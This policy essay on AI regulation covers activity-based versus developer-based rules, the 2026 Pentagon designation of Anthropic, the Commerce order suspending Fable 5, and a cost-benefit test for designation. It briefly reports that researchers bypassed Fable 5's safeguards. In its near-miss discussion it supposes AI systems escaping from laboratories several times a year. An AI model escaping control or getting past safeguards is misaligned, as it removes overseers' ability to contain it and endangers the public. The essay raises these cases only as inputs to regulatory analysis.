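Governments should therefore judge an activity-based rule mainly by its effect on people who intend to obey the law or who need a bank. These people probably run most agents, and Reed and colleagues' account of misread data and unforeseen risks applies to them. An argument for activity-based rules is weak if it rests on catching criminals who use downloaded models.

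### Measuring the shift

Nobody yet has evidence for AI like the evidence on mortgages. Researchers could collect it if a state passed a law on running agents and they began counting agents before the law took effect. They could survey businesses in that state and in similar states without such a law, and record which model each agent uses, who runs it and where, and whose money or data it can reach.

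Suppose the law exempts businesses that run an open model on their own machines. The results might look like these invented figures.

| Share of agents on exempt systems | Before the law | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 20% | 32% |
| Similar states without it | 20% | 27% |

Exempt systems gained 12 points in the state with the law, but they would probably have gained seven without it, so the law moved about 5% of agents. The comparison with other states is essential because businesses also choose open models for other reasons, including price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model. With prices that far apart, many businesses would switch without the law.

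Researchers would also have to look beyond the computer's location. A business could move its agent to a server abroad and still let it pay from the same local account, leaving the same people at risk. Looking only at location would miss this, just as a regulator could have missed risk from leveraged loans by counting the loans at banks and ignoring what banks had lent to funds.

The method would not work for laws on developers. A large developer is likely to follow one set of procedures throughout the country, so there would be no unaffected state to compare. Researchers could instead compare countries, or track whether customers left the covered companies' models faster after a new duty began. Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028, so they have time to establish a baseline.

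Finally, they would need to know whether the agents that moved did more harm. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, so the expected total is 20 incidents. A law halves the chance for agents that stay under it, but 50 agents move to exempt systems, where the chance is 4%. The expected total falls to 11.5 incidents, with 9.5 among the 950 agents that stayed and two among the 50 that moved. On these figures, the law would raise the expected total only if more than a third of the agents moved.

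## What a regulator must prove before it acts

Researchers can measure how a law changes risk only after it takes effect, so the government must first act on weaker evidence. How much it must prove depends on how it brings a company under special rules. A legislature can set a threshold in a statute, an agency can make a finding about one company, or officials can press a company privately and use whatever legal power they have if it refuses. American AI developers faced all three approaches in 2026.

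### Thresholds and findings

Illinois does not have to prove that a developer with revenue above $500m is dangerous, because its legislature has already made that judgement about the whole class. In court, the developer can argue only that it falls outside the definition or that the law is unconstitutional. A regulator can therefore apply a threshold quickly once the law exists, but any errors in it last until someone changes the number. The EU's compute threshold, for example, covers the obsolete GPT-4 but misses two stronger open models.

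An agency that must make a finding before it acts bears the burden of proof. FSOC's final review of MetLife took 17 months, and the resulting designation still failed in court, but the slow process let MetLife answer the case against it and gave the judge a set of reasons to evaluate.

Agencies can also move fast. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that it would label the company a supply chain risk, and it formally did so four days later. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

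The law behind the label concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage military systems. The Pentagon argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to tamper with its models, and that courts should defer to it on national security. Lin accepted that she owed deference but found no basis for suspecting sabotage. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which an official prepared one business day after Hegseth's announcement while also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The law required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. Lin also found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

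FSOC lost because its very large record had gaps, while the Pentagon had almost no record. Courts can evidently check a hurried finding, even one that invokes national security, but the final ruling took six months. Lin's earlier temporary order limited the damage. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, thinks that without it the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Fortune (2026), a narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still pending in a federal appeals court when Lin ruled.

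### The order of June 2026

The order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began when Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the Treasury Secretary privately that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

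Sacks said the fault could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could also find. It added that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Without a public record or an independent test, outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented a serious attack or shut down two models for 18 days over a minor problem.

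The legal basis was uncertain too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But using a model over the internet may not be an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code, and under Commerce's own rules, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet it covered foreign nationals from every country.

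A court might never have considered whether Commerce had good reasons for its order. Title 50 of the U.S. Code generally exempts export control decisions from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. That is probably why Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued on 23 June, argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers rather than that it had reasoned badly. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for a judge to decide.

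### The critique of "presidential regulation"

Meyer and Sitaraman's *Presidential Regulation* (2025) names this style of government. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they define it as the president using his own powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly direct. Courts review such action less closely than ordinary agency rules, and it goes through fewer procedures. Meyer and Sitaraman think it is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or ordinary regulation.

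*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies this critique to the June order and to the White House's reported pressure on OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The label fits the June order only loosely, because an agency signed the letter under a statute. But the exemption for export controls gave Commerce much of the freedom that Meyer and Sitaraman attribute to presidents.

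They also argue that closer judicial scrutiny of agencies makes presidential regulation more attractive. If so, a court that demands a high standard of proof and a full record from an agency may encourage officials to use presidential powers that require no such record, much as the mortgage rules moved lending elsewhere.

| | Threshold in a statute | Finding by an agency | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
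| **Speed** | Immediate once the law exists | 17 months for MetLife, four days for Anthropic | Hours or days |
| **Typical error** | Misjudges companies near the line | Misjudges one company | Acts on a claim that nobody has independently checked |
| **Reasons given** | One set for the whole class | Written reasons about the company | Often none in public |
| **Judicial review** | Whether the company fits the definition and the law is valid | Whether the agency reasoned properly | Limited, and the dispute may end first |

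Speed is an advantage if a model can help someone attack a power grid this week. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency that could act quickly. It would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published a written decision within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow fault might need only a repair and monitoring.

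Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government throughout, and the agency he proposes could check a claim quickly because it would already have tested the model before release. He also thinks the June episode answers the objection that industry would capture such an agency, since a company's private report had led to the shutdown. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it competes with Anthropic and invests in it, but a government agency that could repeat the test would not need to guess at them.

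### The MetLife findings applied to an AI developer

Collyer faulted FSOC's treatment of the likelihood of MetLife's distress, the damage that distress could cause and the cost of designation. If Congress gave a new AI agency a power modelled on FSOC's, and the agency named a laboratory because criminals could use its models to shut down hospitals, the agency would have some evidence on each point.

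| | Evidence that exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | Hacking tests, inspections of the laboratory's security, incidents such as the Hugging Face breach | How many criminals would try, how often they would succeed |
| **Size** | Records of past attacks on hospitals | Whether AI would let attackers hit hundreds of hospitals at once |
| **Cost** | The laboratory's accounts, customers' losses in the June shutdown | The value of uses that never happen, the harm if customers move to less safe models |

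Inspectors could look for weak passwords or careless monitoring at the laboratory as evidence of likelihood. That would answer Collyer's objection if the agency's guidance promised an assessment of vulnerability, but it would not satisfy a law that required a probability.

The size of the harm is harder to estimate. The agency would need a scenario, because counting the laboratory's customers would repeat FSOC's mistake of adding up exposures. To take invented figures, if an attack closed 200 hospitals for ten days and each lost $2m a day, the direct loss would be $4bn. It would be $1bn with 50 hospitals and $8bn with 400. Deaths and delayed treatment would add to the harm. A judge could examine every step of that estimate, which Judge Collyer could not do with FSOC's.

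Cost should be the easiest to estimate, especially if Congress listed an AI developer's duties in the statute. For insurers, Congress let a regulator write the duties after the designation. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, Collyer reasoned that an agency that ignores cost cannot know whether it is doing more harm than good.

The agency should also explain why a lighter measure would not work. Collyer never ruled on alternatives, and Lin could insist on them only because the supply chain law required them. An AI statute could include the same requirement. If the laboratory could remove the danger by limiting one hacking tool to verified security firms, the agency would have to justify regulating the whole company.

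### What Loper Bright changed

Under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision (1984), courts accepted the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently and explained it well.

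In the MetLife case, Collyer accepted that FSOC had authority to interpret the Dodd-Frank Act, but after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide independently whether the words "could pose a threat" require any assessment of likelihood. FSOC could still win on that point, because its reading may well be the best one. It might also keep its power to consider other risk-related factors that it "deems appropriate", since under *Loper Bright* Congress can still give an agency discretion that courts must respect within limits.

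After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on facts and predictions. If an agency predicts how likely an attack is, a judge should still ask only whether it considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly. So the decision would matter most if an AI agency stretched an old law to cover something new. How far it applies to export controls is less clear, because it rested on the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress can reduce the uncertainty by saying plainly which terms an agency may define, as the FRONTIER Act does for "substantially" modified models.

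### When does designation pay?

The cost-benefit test for naming a developer fits on one line:

designation pays if p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of a disaster in a given year, r is the share of that risk that designation removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the yearly cost of designation. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C ÷ (r × L), and designation is worth its cost if p is higher. All the figures below are invented.

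| Loss (L) | Share of risk removed (r) | Yearly cost (C) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500bn | 20% | $1bn | 1% |
| $5tn | 20% | $1bn | 0.1% |
| $500bn | 5% | $50m | 0.2% |

In the first row, designation would remove 20% of a possible $500bn loss, or $100bn, so a yearly cost of $1bn is worth paying if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If the loss is ten times as large, a chance of 0.1% is enough. The lighter duties in the last row, perhaps only testing and incident reports, remove much less risk, but they also cost less and are worth imposing at a chance of 0.2%. An agency that is unsure about p therefore has a good reason to start with cheap duties.

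Experts who agree on everything except p could still reach opposite conclusions. In the first row, designation is worth $2bn a year, twice its cost, if p is 2%, but $200m, a fifth of its cost, if p is 0.2%.

Experience cannot settle the disagreement soon. If the true chance of a disaster were 1% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one, or 99% if the true chance were 0.1% a year. Ruling out a 1% annual chance with reasonable confidence would take about 300 years without a disaster, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

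Counting near-misses gives regulators only part of what they need to estimate p. Suppose AI systems escape from laboratories four times a year and one escape in 400 becomes a disaster. Then p is about 1%. Regulators can count the escapes, but they cannot observe the share that become disasters, and if that share is really one in 4,000, p is 0.1%. Nobody has measured how much risk designation removes (r) or seen a loss of this size (L), but tests can narrow the range for r and scenarios can narrow it for L.

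### Is the test the wrong check?

Schwarcz and Zaring would rely on the need for agreement among FSOC's members instead of such a calculation. Their argument about deterrence also suggests that the formula leaves out a benefit. If naming one laboratory led its rivals to remove an equal amount of risk, the benefit would double and the break-even probability in the first row would fall to 0.5%.

Nobody can measure that effect either, but it is a fair objection to any test that counts only the named company. A strict test also gives officials who do not want to act an easy excuse, because they can choose a low p and no critic can prove them wrong.

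The events of 2026 weaken the argument from structure. A single department sent the June letter, and the official who assessed Anthropic's supply chain risk was negotiating against the company. Even a council offers less protection than it did when Schwarcz and Zaring wrote in 2017, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, as Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

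A written calculation would at least force officials to state their assumptions. The best compromise is to make an agency publish the break-even probability and explain why it believes the actual probability is higher, without requiring it to prove an exact figure. A court could then reject an explanation that contradicted the evidence, as Lin did, but it could not demand precision that nobody has. An agency should have the same duty when it decides not to act on a serious warning.

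### Who would write the rules on activities?

Supporters of activity-based rules face the same demand for proof, but first they have to identify who has the power to write them. In the United States, several bodies could write some of the rules.

Existing regulators could each cover their own industry. IAPP reports that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, favours this approach and wants independent testing to support it. Bank regulators could limit what a bank's agents may pay, but they have no authority over a supermarket's agents.

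The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses. To show that a practice is unfair, it must prove a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test suits an AI agent that overcharges customers better than one that hacks another company. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that relying on laws written for other purposes builds up "regulatory debt", and they want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

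A regulator that wrote a rule for every agent under an old statute would also risk losing in court. Legion invoked the major questions doctrine in its lawsuit. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make a decision of great economic importance. State legislatures don't have this problem because they have general power to make laws.

Thomas proposes a new body modelled on FINRA. Every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The body would write rules for its members, and a federal supervisor would have to approve them. For open-weight models, the supervisor would write the rules itself, and the duties would fall on the businesses that deploy the models. Those businesses could use only models on an approved register, and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. This activity-based rule would fill the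 gap left by foreign developers. Thomas accepts that the full scheme needs legislation.

An activity-based rule, whoever writes it, needs evidence about the activity but no finding about each deployer. For common harms, that evidence is much easier to get than an estimate of p. Suppose 100,000 businesses run agents that can make payments, and 2% of them lose an average of $1m a year to their agents' mistakes, for a total of $2bn. If spending limits cost each business $3,000 a year, or $300m in all, and prevent a fifth of the loss, they save $400m, which is $100m more than they cost.

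A regulator could test that claim before imposing the rule on everyone by requiring 20,000 randomly chosen businesses to adopt the limits and comparing them with 20,000 others. If the limits work as expected, about 320 businesses in the first group would suffer a loss, compared with 400 in the second. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

No trial could show that spending limits or access controls prevent a once-in-a-century disaster. But the regulator does not have to prove that they do if they prevent enough ordinary losses to cover their cost.
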